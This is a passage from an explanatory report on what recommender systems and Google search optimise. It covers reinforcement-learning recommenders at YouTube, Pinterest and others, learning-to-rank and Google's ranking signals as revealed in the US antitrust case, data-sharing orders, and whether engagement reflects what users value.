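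The move to a single Transformer has widened this gap. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, observes that earlier versions of the code showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. A hand-written rule like that is easy to spot. If a Transformer learned a similar preference from users' behaviour, it would be spread across the unpublished parameters, and reading the code would not reveal it.

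Outsiders also can't be sure which parts of the code are running. X has labels for posts that fish for replies, and it states their effect in the December code: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." But X has not published the final switch that would apply this rule. Mick believes the switch is on but acknowledges having no way to confirm it.

The launch metric is the hardest thing to recover from the code. X may have chosen a weight of 20 for copied links by testing its effect on time spent, return visits or survey answers. The same weight would reflect a different kind of objective in each case.

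## Are these systems trained to plan for the long term?

Several companies train their recommenders on what people do hours or days after a recommendation, as well as on the next click. But the deployed systems with published designs give each candidate a learned score and sort by that score, without first working out a sequence of future recommendations.

A recommender is *myopic* if it scores items only by the user's next response. Suppose a viewer would watch a gossip clip for six minutes and then close the app. If shown a tutorial instead, they would watch it for five minutes, skip the next video, and then watch two more for four and three minutes. A myopic system would rank the clip higher because it is watched for a minute longer, while a system that counts the whole visit would rank the tutorial higher because it leads to 12 minutes of viewing rather than six.

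### Recommendation as a series of choices

To apply reinforcement learning to such a choice, engineers first define a *state*, which is what the system knows about the viewer at that moment. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Pinterest tested on videos. Its state consists of an embedding of the viewer plus the latest recommendations and the viewer's response to each. An *action* is the choice of a video or a whole slate, and the *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

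The *reward* is a number computed from the response. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, give a music recommender 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of the track that the listener played. A *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

total = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and minutes as the reward, the tutorial is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 3 = 10.4. The discount, γ, largely determines how far ahead the system plans. At 0.9, the value Matveev and colleagues use, a reward ten steps later counts 35% as much as an immediate one. At 0.75, the value in RecoMind, it counts 6% as much.

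A video's *long-term value* is the expected total if the system shows it now and the policy makes all the later choices.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

REINFORCE is a learning method that adjusts the policy directly, making choices more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed them. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, applied it to one of YouTube's many candidate generators. The policy is a softmax over millions of videos, as in the 2016 network, but the loss also takes account of what happened after the click:

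loss = −*w* · *R* · log π(video | state)

Here π is the probability that the new policy would recommend the video, and *R* is the discounted total of rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. PLUM's loss has a similar form, but its reward concerns a single click.

The weight *w* corrects for the source of the data. Most of the log comes from older versions of the policy and from other recommenders, so it contains many examples of the items they showed often. Chen and colleagues simulated the problem with ten items, with rewards of 1 to 10, and an old policy that showed the worst item most often and the best one least often. Without a correction, the new policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it, so the best and worst items each get a probability of 4.5%.

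The correction divides the new policy's probability by the old one's:

*w* = π(video | state) / β(video | state)

If the old policy would show a video 1% of the time and the new one 4%, the example counts four times as much. In the simulation, the corrected policy learned to choose the best item every time. YouTube could not record β because the team did not control some of the recommenders, so a second softmax estimates it from the log.

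An exact correction would also include a ratio for every later recommendation in the period. The product of many ratios varies wildly, so Chen and colleagues kept only the first and capped it at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%. Matveev and colleagues later got slightly better results in offline estimates by keeping up to ten ratios.

Another change accounts for the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. The corrected policy tends to put nearly all its probability on the single best video and loses track of the second best. If the system draws *K* videos from the policy, the chance that a given video appears at least once is 1 − (1 − π)^*K*. Training on this chance instead of π multiplies each update by

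*K*(1 − π)^(*K*−1)

With *K* = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 when a video's probability is tiny, 3.3 when it is 10% and 0.08 when it is 30%. Training therefore raises a good video's probability quickly until the video is likely to appear on the page, then slows so that other videos' probabilities can rise too. The derivation assumes that the viewer interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the other videos shown.

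YouTube tested the changes one after another on live traffic:

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding some randomness to recommendations and training on the results | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Correcting for older policies | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for several videos per page | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Correcting for older policies also nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the items the old model favoured. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in videos viewed as a sign that people enjoyed the recommendations more. But they also count the last change as an improvement, although it reduced the number of videos viewed. They report no survey results for either change.

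These tests provide little evidence about the benefit of looking further ahead, because the test and control models in each experiment used the same reward. The gains came from handling the data better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that YouTube tested components against a changing baseline and did not replace its whole recommender.

### SlateQ

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019) tested the time horizon more directly, in the model that ranks YouTube's homepage. The main obstacle was the number of possible slates, or ordered lists of recommendations. Filling ten places from 300 candidates allows about 5 × 10²⁴ slates, far too many to learn a value for each.

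Their method, SlateQ, assumes that a viewer chooses at most one video from a slate and that what happens next depends only on that choice. The value of a slate is then a sum over its videos:

value of slate = Σ P(click on *i* | slate) × *Q*(*i*)

*Q*(*i*) is the long-term value of video *i* once the viewer has clicked on it. If three videos have click chances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 and long-term values of 10, 30 and 8 minutes, together they contribute 2 + 3 + 0.4 = 5.4 minutes. The system only has to learn values for single videos.

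The network learns *Q* partly from its own estimates. The label for a clicked video is the immediate engagement plus the discounted value of the slate on the viewer's next visit, which an earlier copy of the network estimates. The discount depends on elapsed time because people return at irregular intervals. If the discount halves the value each day, and a viewer watches for 8 minutes and returns the next day to a slate worth 20, the label is 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 18.

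The live test ran for three weeks. The new model had the same network design and inputs as the production model, but it predicted engagement over a longer period. Engagement time per session was consistently and significantly higher than in the control group. The paper shows the gain in a chart but does not state its size or how many days of behaviour the model counted. The experiment is good evidence that predicting over a longer period can increase engagement, but the paper does not report whether viewers were more satisfied.

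### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

Wu and colleagues describe a system that replaced a hand-built scoring formula, first on YouTube's watch page and later on the homepage and in Shorts. Its state consists of the viewer and a set of candidates, and its action is the order in which the candidates are shown. The main reward is the viewer's satisfaction with what they watch.

Earlier slate methods typically assumed that a viewer who clicks on nothing is worth nothing afterwards. YouTube estimates the satisfaction such a viewer will get later and subtracts it when calculating the lift. For a given order,

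total value = value of leaving + Σ P(click on *i*) × lift(*i*)

The click probabilities follow the cascade model, in which the viewer considers each video in turn and clicks, leaves or moves on. A video can therefore reduce the value of everything below it by making viewers leave.

To see how to order two neighbouring videos, let *c* be the chance of a click, *l* the chance of leaving and *L* the lift. Their combined value is

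A first: *c*ₐ*L*ₐ + (1 − *c*ₐ − *l*ₐ)*c*_b*L*_b

B first: *c*_b*L*_b + (1 − *c*_b − *l*_b)*c*ₐ*L*ₐ

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should come first if *c*ₐ*L*ₐ/(*c*ₐ + *l*ₐ) is greater than *c*_b*L*_b/(*c*_b + *l*_b). Swapping the two doesn't affect the chance that the viewer reaches the videos below them, so the same comparison works for every neighbouring pair. The best order for the whole list comes from sorting by

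score = *p*_click / (*p*_click + *p*_leave) × lift

The fraction is the chance that a viewer who either clicks or leaves at this video will click.

| Video | Chance of a click | Chance of leaving | Lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.02 | 8 | 6.67 |

Video A has twice the click chance of video B and a larger lift. Multiplying click chance by lift gives 2.0 for A and 0.8 for B, which would put A first. But A also drives away a fifth of the people who consider it, so total lift is higher when B is shown first. Showing B first gives 0.1 × 8 + 0.88 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.56, while showing A first gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 8 = 2.48.

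The version YouTube first launched multiplied click rate by lift, and raised long-term satisfaction by 0.21%. Adding the chance of leaving to that version raised it by 0.66% (95% confidence interval 0.60% to 0.72%), about three times the original gain.

Ignoring the value of leaving helped the watch page's own metric (+0.2%) but reduced satisfaction across YouTube (−0.46%), and an example suggests why. Suppose a regular viewer will get 50 points of satisfaction if they leave, 52 if they click on a news clip and 54 if they click on a documentary. The score multiplies these points by a fraction that reflects the chance of a click, 0.6 for the clip and 0.5 for the documentary. If the value of leaving isn't subtracted first, the clip wins by 31.2 to 27, because the point totals are nearly equal and the click chances decide the order. Subtracting the 50 points for leaving makes the documentary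 win by 2.0 to 1.2.

The Learned Ranking Function has only about 10,000 parameters because much larger models have already predicted clicks, watch time and other responses. It takes those predictions as inputs, along with features of the viewer and the video. YouTube trains it continuously on behaviour from the past few days. One part uses pages where nobody clicked to learn the value of leaving, another uses clicked videos to learn the lift, and a third learns the chances of clicking and leaving.

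Each version of the model ranks videos for about 1% of traffic and learns from the responses, so there is no need to correct for data from older policies. The estimated lift can still include effects that the video didn't cause. For example, someone with a free evening is more likely both to click now and to watch more later. The live tests are therefore better evidence that the ranking works than the lift estimates are.

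The system must also keep several secondary objectives at acceptable levels. YouTube now adjusts the weights during training so that the ranking score keeps a minimum correlation with each secondary reward, measured on videos that the system occasionally moves to the top at random. One change to the model's design shifted a secondary objective by 13.15% with fixed weights, but by only 1.46% with adjusted weights. Engineers still choose how much each objective should matter and tune those settings in live experiments.

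### Trying to bring people back

Some platforms want to optimise *retention*, meaning whether people keep returning. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kuaishou launched a reinforcement learning system for this purpose and that it increased both retention and daily users. The paper explains that credit for a return visit is hard to divide among the many videos someone saw beforehand.

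In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signals that could stand in for retention on Pinterest, where people save images. They studied users who had been active on at most one day a week and tried to predict which would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users became that active. The model's AUC was 0.65 to 0.70, where random guessing would give 0.5.

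Clicking on many Pins and browsing lightly across many topics at first appeared to predict frequent use. After the team adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen and how they usually behaved, both predicted less frequent use, while saving Pins and exploring related ones still predicted more. Pinterest therefore rewards a recommendation for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, and treats opening a Pin and closing it within a second as a bad sign. It uses these signals in its home feed, related Pins, search and notifications.

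Measures of engagement and retention improved in the live tests, but the evidence for the signals themselves is weaker. The median time before returning was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes than for others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational, and keen users may both stay longer and return sooner.

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, avoids reinforcement learning in its video feed. In *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the computation it requires and its instability. They instead add ordinary predictions of later behaviour to the existing ranking model. One predicts *slide time*, the time a viewer spends on the videos that follow the current one, up to a limit. Slide time is higher for videos far down the feed because only active viewers get there,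 so one version compares each video only with others at similar depths. Another version counts only later videos that seem connected to the current one, for example because they share its author or category, or come soon after it. A separate prediction estimates how long the viewer will spend on the same author's videos over seven days.

The final score combines these predictions with immediate ones such as watch time and completion. Live tests over several days gave mixed results:

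| Added prediction | Videos viewed | Watch time | Return visits over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide time, adjusted for position | +2.49% | −0.04% | +0.02% |
| Slide time on connected videos | −1.92% | +1.23% | +0.11% |
| Time with the same author over seven days | −0.50% | +0.35% | +0.21% |

The prediction with the longest horizon increased return visits the most. The choice of which later videos to credit to an earlier one is still partly arbitrary, because two videos can be similar without the first leading the viewer to the second. A viewer who loves cooking might have watched the later cooking videos anyway.

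Pinterest's RecoMind produced much larger gains. In a test on 40 million users, it increased videos watched by 8.85%, videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81% and saves by 3.69%. The new policy ranked videos by the predicted total of saves during the rest of the session, while the control ranked them by the predicted chance of an immediate save. This comparison isolates the effect of the longer horizon well. But the control's single prediction is simpler than the formulas used at X or YouTube, so the same method might add less to systems like theirs.

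### How long is "long-term"?

Companies use the phrase for periods ranging from minutes to months.

| System | What the reward or prediction covers |
|---|---|
| RecoMind, Pinterest | The rest of the session, with a steep discount |
| Pinterest's later signals | Actions in the rest of the session, chosen because they predict return |
| REINFORCE recommender, YouTube | 4 to 10 hours |
| Learned Ranking Function, YouTube | At most the few days of behaviour in its training data |
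| SlateQ, YouTube | An undisclosed number of days |
| Taobao | The session, plus seven days for each author |

*xMTF* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to combine a video platform's predictions into one score, and treats daily watch time as its long-term measure. By contrast, *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work at Spotify on listening habits that develop over months. Spotify's designers started with a general reinforcement learning problem and reduced it to two predictions: whether someone will briefly try a podcast or album if Spotify recommends it, and how strong a habit they will then form.

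Using reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make a system plan for the long term. Matveev and colleagues observe that Kuaishou's OneRec uses it to make the recommender agree with a reward model, rather than to optimise reward over time. A system can also look ahead without reinforcement learning, as Taobao's seven-day prediction does.

### Does the system plan when it makes a recommendation?

Planning in the ordinary sense means comparing possible sequences of events before choosing the first step. YouTube's ranking function instead computes a lift for each candidate, which reflects what tended to follow similar clicks in the past, and sorts the list. SlateQ and RecoMind also look up learned values, while the REINFORCE recommender uses learned probabilities. RecoMind simulates whole sessions, but only during training.

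A learned value can still favour choices whose benefits come later. Suppose the first episode of a cooking series often brings viewers back the next evening for the second. Training will raise the first episode's value, and the system will show it more, although it has no plan to show the second. The value also depends on what the current recommender usually does next. If it rarely suggests the second episode, the first will get a lower value than it could have. Retraining on the results of each new policy can gradually correct this. The value reflects whatever tends to follow a video, whether the video satisfies a viewer's tastes or changes them.

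Matveev and colleagues tested a method that does plan at the moment of recommendation. Their program generates several sequences of eight tracks. After each track, a second model predicts whether the listener would like it and how much of it they would play, and the program adds this prediction to the listener's history before choosing the next track. It then recommends the first track of the sequence with the highest discounted total.

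Generating more sequences raised the predicted reward. With enough sequences, a model that had learned only from immediate positive responses slightly outperformed the reinforcement learning model on this estimate. However, the same model of listeners both selected the sequences and scored the results, so errors in that model could explain part of the gain. The tests used a public dataset of five billion music interactions and involved no live users.

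Speed is another obstacle. Ie and colleagues note that production recommenders often have only tens of milliseconds to respond. Sixteen sequences of eight tracks would require 128 choices and 128 predicted responses for a single recommendation.

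## What does a search engine optimise?

Someone who didn't make a search can still read the query and a page and judge how well they match. Google pays about 16,000 people to make such judgements, and it uses both the judgements and clicks to train and test its rankings.

### Learning to rank

Training a model to put results in order is called *learning to rank*. The simplest method scores each page separately. For example, raters might grade pages from 0 (useless) to 3 (excellent), and the model learns to predict the grades by reducing the squared error. Users see only the order, so a smaller error doesn't always mean a better ranking. If two pages have grades of 3 and 2, a model that predicts 2.4 and 2.6 puts them in the wrong order with a total squared error of 0.72. A model that predicts 1.5 and 0.5 gets the order right, but its error is 4.5.

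*Pairwise* methods train on comparisons instead. If page *i* is better than page *j* for a query, and the model gives them scores *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

This is the cross-entropy loss from click prediction, applied to the question of which page should come first. If the better page is one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and if it is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. Training pushes the two scores apart with a force of

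1 / (1 + e^(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

which is 0.73 when the better page is one point behind, 0.27 when it is one point ahead, and less than 0.01 when it is five points ahead.

The pairwise loss treats a mistake at the bottom of the page like a mistake at the top, where most people look. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, judges the whole list and gives the top more weight. It converts each grade *rel* into a gain of 2^*rel* − 1, so grades of 3, 2 and 0 become gains of 7, 3 and 0. It then divides each gain by a number that grows with the rank, and adds up the results:

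DCG = Σ (2^*rel* − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

The divisor is 1 at the first rank, 1.58 at the second and 2 at the third. If the engine shows the three pages in the order 2, 3, 0, the total is 3 + 7/1.58 + 0 = 7.42. The best order, 3, 2, 0, gives 7 + 3/1.58 = 8.89. NDCG is the ratio of the two, 7.42/8.89 = 0.83. The order 3, 0, 2 scores 8.5/8.89 = 0.96. Both imperfect lists have one pair in the wrong order, but swapping the top two pages lowers the score nearly four times as much as swapping the bottom two.

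NDCG is hard to train on directly because it changes only when pages swap places, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. A common solution keeps the pairwise method but multiplies the adjustment for each pair by the change in NDCG that swapping the two pages would cause. NDCG also doesn't penalise repetition. It adds up the pages' gains independently, so ten copies of one excellent page would get a perfect score.

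### From trillions of pages to ten links

Much of what outsiders know about Google's ranking comes from an antitrust case that the US Department of Justice and 11 states brought against the company in 2020. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice-president who leads its search quality team, testified in October 2023 that the web has trillions of pages and Google's index has hundreds of billions, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023).

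Like the index at the back of a book, the search index lists the pages that contain each word. A program finds the pages listed under every word in the query. As many as ten million pages can match, so the lists begin with pages that are likely to be good, and the program stops when it has tens of thousands. Nayak explained this step under cross-examination, as recorded in that afternoon's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Quick scoring then cuts these pages to several hundred, slower models rescore the best of those, and about ten links appear on the screen.

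The scoring relies on several hundred *signals*, which are numbers that describe a page or its match with the query. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim described three basic signals to an expert witness for Google, according to notes in the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). They are the links that point to a page, the words on the page, and how long earlier users stayed there before returning to the results. Together they produce a score for how relevant the page is to the query. A separate quality score estimates how trustworthy the page is and mostly stays the same across queries. PageRank, the link-based measure Google started with, is now one input to the quality score.

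Nayak gave the same expert more detail, recorded in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google builds its main signals as weighted sums of the logarithms of raw signals. This amounts to multiplying the raw signals, each raised to a power, which is how YouTube combined its predictions. Using logarithms also gives diminishing returns. If a raw signal were a count of links, going from 10 to 100 would help a page as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

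Kim called almost all the signals "hand-crafted", though engineers make most of them by fitting a curve to page contents, clicks and raters' labels, then choosing thresholds. They can read and adjust each curve, so they know what to fix when a ranking goes wrong.

### Navboost

Navboost, which Google has used since about 2005, is a large table that records how often people clicked on each page after each query, so it relies more on stored clicks than on prediction. The table covers 13 months of searches by all users, with separate counts for different locations and for phones and desktop computers. The separate counts help with ambiguous queries. In an internal example from 2014, people who typed "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer wanted a publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub.

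Before 2017 the table covered 18 months. Google shortened it after tests found that doing so made no meaningful difference to search quality. A smaller company would find it much harder to collect this much data. Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much as Google gets in 13 months, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies in the case.

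A companion system called Glue records how people use the rest of the results page, such as maps and images. It logs clicks, how long the cursor hovers over an item and how long people stay on the page. Another program uses Glue as one of its signals for selecting which of these features to show.

### RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed

A table of past clicks is no help with a query nobody has typed before, so Google added neural networks that can apply what they learn from one query to similar ones.

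RankBrain, launched in 2015, estimates a page's relevance to a query from the text of both. It takes too much computation to run on hundreds of pages, so it rescores only the top 20 or 30. It also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". DeepRank can, because it uses BERT, a Transformer that Google researchers published in 2018. Nayak gave the example of someone asking whether they can pick up another person's medicine at a pharmacy. The older system returned a page about filling prescriptions, whereas with DeepRank, Google returned one about whether a friend or relative may collect a prescription.

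RankEmbed helps find pages as well as rank them. It embeds queries and pages in the same space and compares them by dot product, much as YouTube's candidate generator does with viewers and videos. This adds a few pages to those from the word index, including relevant pages that lack some of the query's words.

All three models learn from clicks and raters' scores. Google trains RankBrain and the BERT version of RankEmbed on search logs, then fine-tunes them on the ratings. Nayak agreed that ratings alone would not be enough to train RankBrain. But later models need fewer clicks. DeepRank uses a little more than half as much log data as RankBrain, and RankEmbed uses a small percentage of what DeepRank uses.

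The US District Court for the District of Columbia describes RankEmbed's data as an undisclosed percentage of 70 days of search logs, plus the raters' scores. This is a hundredth of the data behind earlier ranking models. The notes of Nayak's 2025 call describe a sample from a single month, perhaps because they refer to a different version. Nayak testified in 2023 that RankEmbed was particularly helpful for rare queries, but according to the 2025 notes it can perform poorly on them. Both statements could be true if RankEmbed handles rare queries better than word matching does, but not as well as it handles common ones.

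Google balances the outputs of the three models against its other signals, rather than letting any of them determine the ranking alone, because neural networks are hard to understand and control. This may be changing, since by January 2025 Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up" to give language models a larger role, according to the notes of Nayak's call.

### The raters' score

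Google's main measure of search quality is the *information satisfaction* score, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100 and comes entirely from raters. They follow 160 pages of public guidelines and judge whether each result is relevant to the query and comes from a reliable source. Google combines the ratings for each query, then for a set of queries. To explain the scale, Nayak estimated that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Google has at times measured its lead over Bing at three to four points.

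An engineer can test a new ranking formula on a standard set of perhaps 15,000 queries. Most of its results already have ratings from earlier tests, so raters grade only the rest. These tests are quick and need little or no approval, so engineers run many of them.

Google has two other kinds of test. Raters can compare the old and new results side by side, which is slower. In a live experiment, Google can interleave the two rankings and compare the clicks each one gets. Google used all three kinds of test before it shortened the period of data that Navboost uses. The people who decide on a launch also consider speed, computing capacity and how much the change would complicate the system.

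An internal presentation from 2019 acknowledged that raters get only a few minutes to understand a topic on which the user may have years of experience. Nayak accepted that a change could raise IS without improving results for actual users, but he argued that IS matches helpfulness well overall.

His evidence was a set of experiments in which Google changed the quality of the results and measured how much people searched. Better results led to more searching, even though users weren't told about the change. The relationship was roughly linear over the range tested. Google redacted the size of the effect, so outsiders can't tell how closely a point of IS corresponds to anything users would notice.

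### Where Google uses clicks, and where it distrusts them

Clicks affect Google's results through Navboost, through the signal for how long people stay on a page, through the training of the neural networks and through the live experiments. But according to the notes of Nayak's call, Google avoids simply "predicting clicks", because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for a good experience.

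He gave more reasons in his testimony. Old pages have had longer to collect clicks, so a ranking based on clicks tends to become stale. Rare queries get few clicks, so a handful of careless clicks can distort the result. According to the notes of the call, an engineer also had to correct an early click signal for position bias.

Clickbait causes the most direct conflict between raters' scores and live experiments. Nayak testified that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When Google moves a clickbait page down, some users still go looking for it, which counts as a loss in the live experiment. Google therefore uses the raters' score as its main measure and treats live results as additional evidence.

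Time spent on a page also means something different in search than in a video feed. If someone clicks a link and returns to the results after five seconds, the page probably didn't answer the question, so the short visit counts against it. A feed also counts a short view against a video, but every extra minute of viewing is spent in the company's own app. In search, people usually spend that time on someone else's website, and it matters to the ranking as evidence that the page was useful. The evidence is imperfect, because someone checking a phone number may need only five seconds.

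### Does search maximise clicks or time?

Nayak testified that Google sets goals for IS and the page-quality score every year, and a December 2020 presentation to the search quality team included the goals for 2021. Neither score rewards time spent on Google, and the trial evidence doesn't support the claim that Google's ranking simply maximises clicks.

Nayak had reasons to play down clicks, though. The government argued that Google's exclusive contracts had given it click data that rivals couldn't match, so in 2023 Google benefited from showing that clicks were only one input among many. By 2025 Google was fighting a proposal to share the data, and its engineers emphasised how much of the ranking a rival could reconstruct from that data. Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected much of both arguments. He found that user data directly improves quality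 at every stage of search, and that Google had overstated the risk of copying.

How often people use search is the closest thing to an engagement target in this evidence. Google treated growth in use as a sign of helpfulness when it tested IS. This is reasonable over long periods, since people tend to return to a tool that works, but over short periods use can also rise when results get worse, as it did with the bug at Bing.

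### Advertising and quality

Google earns most of its search revenue by selling advertisements beside the results. Judge Mehta found that Google's exclusive contracts had let it earn monopoly profits from text advertisements. Revenue isn't part of the IS score, so any conflict between revenue and quality must arise elsewhere, for example in decisions about how many advertisements to show or whether to tolerate weaker results.

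The court's 2024 ruling on liability cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. The bug at Bing raised revenue, which suggests one way this could happen. The study is evidence that Google had little to lose financially from lower quality, but it doesn't establish that Google deliberately lowered quality. Nayak denied that the company had ever settled for "good enough" search.

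The remedies also require Google to disclose material changes to its advertising auctions, so that it can't raise prices for advertisers by adjusting the auctions in secret.

### AI-written answers

In 2024 Google began placing short written answers, called AI Overviews, above some of its search results. A version of Gemini summarises the pages that the search returns. The ranking still matters because it largely determines which pages the model summarises. The Gemini app can also base its answers on a fast search service that uses RankEmbed.

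The feedback behind these answers is less clear than the feedback behind the links. Google considered using click-and-query data in Gemini's initial training but decided that the benefits didn't justify it. The search team then trains Gemini further for its own purposes, including with a model called MAGIT that helps produce text in the right format for AI Overviews. Google trains MAGIT on "Search data", but the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the government never explained what kind of data this was, how much Google used or how much it mattered. It is therefore unclear from the case whether Google tunes its answers on clicks, ratings or something else.

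Google judges AI Overviews partly by the same standard as its links. Elizabeth Reid, who leads Google Search, testified that people who use them search more and are more satisfied, and that US queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced them. The comparison between users and non-users is weak evidence, because people who already search a lot may be more likely to use a new feature. The rise in queries could also have other causes, such as people searching again after an inadequate answer.

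The effect on websites is also disputed. Some evidence in the case suggests that features such as AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary links, but an internal Google document states that a page linked from an overview gets more clicks than it would as an ordinary result. Both can be true if the few pages linked from an overview gain clicks and the other results lose them.

Written answers also make clicks harder to interpret. A user who clicks nothing may have found nothing useful, or may have read the answer above the links and left satisfied. A system that learned only from clicks would treat both cases the same.

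### The order to share click data

Judge Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors the user data behind RankEmbed and Glue. The Glue data includes Navboost's. Each competitor will receive the data at least twice, and the court has yet to set the maximum. Google can withhold its models, signals and raters' scores. It can also withhold the data it uses to train Gemini, because the government hadn't shown that having more searches made Google's AI answers better than its rivals'.

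The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in December with the final judgment, requires competitors to requalify every year. The court expects established ones such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily. A technical committee will help carry out the order and establish privacy protections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

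Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing in the meantime. It argued that it could never recover trade secrets after disclosing them, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Mehta refused in May because the sharing was still months away, but Google may ask again, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The government has also appealed to overturn the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

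The European Union has issued a similar order. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, binding rules have required Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and AI chatbots that search the web. Rivals are to get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data, but the Commission refused (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Those queries matter to DuckDuckGo and other rivals, which told the American court that Google's data would help them most with rare searches.

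Google took the European Commission to court on 29 September and asked for the order to be suspended, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). In a statement quoted in Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026), the company objects that it would have to hand over people's private search histories "without sufficient anonymization".

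## Does engagement measure what users value?

Google's raters can compare a page with a query, but an outsider has nothing similar to compare a stranger's video feed with. Companies that run recommenders therefore rely mainly on users' behaviour to infer what they value.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists use the term *revealed preference* for treating people's choices as evidence of what they prefer. A viewer who watches videos for an hour could have closed the app at any point, so the hour was probably worth more to them than the alternatives. YouTube reasoned this way when it adopted watch time in 2012: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier".

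Behaviour is also more practical to use than opinions, because every user supplies it without extra effort and it is harder to misrepresent. Someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries and then watch football every evening.

Engagement is a poor guide to what users value if their choices depend on something other than what they want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When users had to switch the option on, 0.72% did, but when Meta switched it on for them, 35% left it on. If these choices reflected settled preferences, the two figures would be about the same.

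### When a longer session is worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest wants more chips or wishes the host would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and judges what the visit was worth. The impulsive self only reacts to the current video, and can keep the session going after the reflective self has had enough. Four numbers describe a visit:

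- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self, until it has had enough. Later videos are worth nothing to it.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time each video takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance, after each video, that the impulsive self wants another. The paper calls this "moreishness".

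The useful part of the session lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each gives a net value of *v* − *W*. The overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) videos, and each costs *W*. Adding the two parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the useful part lasts five videos and is worth 5 points. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish but no better.

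| *p* | Average session | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 videos | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 videos | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 videos | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 videos | 0 |
| 9/10 | None, because the user stops visiting | 0 |

Engagement is highest at the exact point where a visit stops being worthwhile to the user. Beyond that point, the user decides on reflection to stop opening the app, so a company that tracked session length would see it grow steadily until the user suddenly left.

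Better videos can produce the same ten-video session. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises to 0.9, the average session again lasts ten videos, but the visit is worth 10 points instead of none. A company can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this problem would remain even if the company cared only about its users' happiness, because the mistake is treating behaviour as preference.

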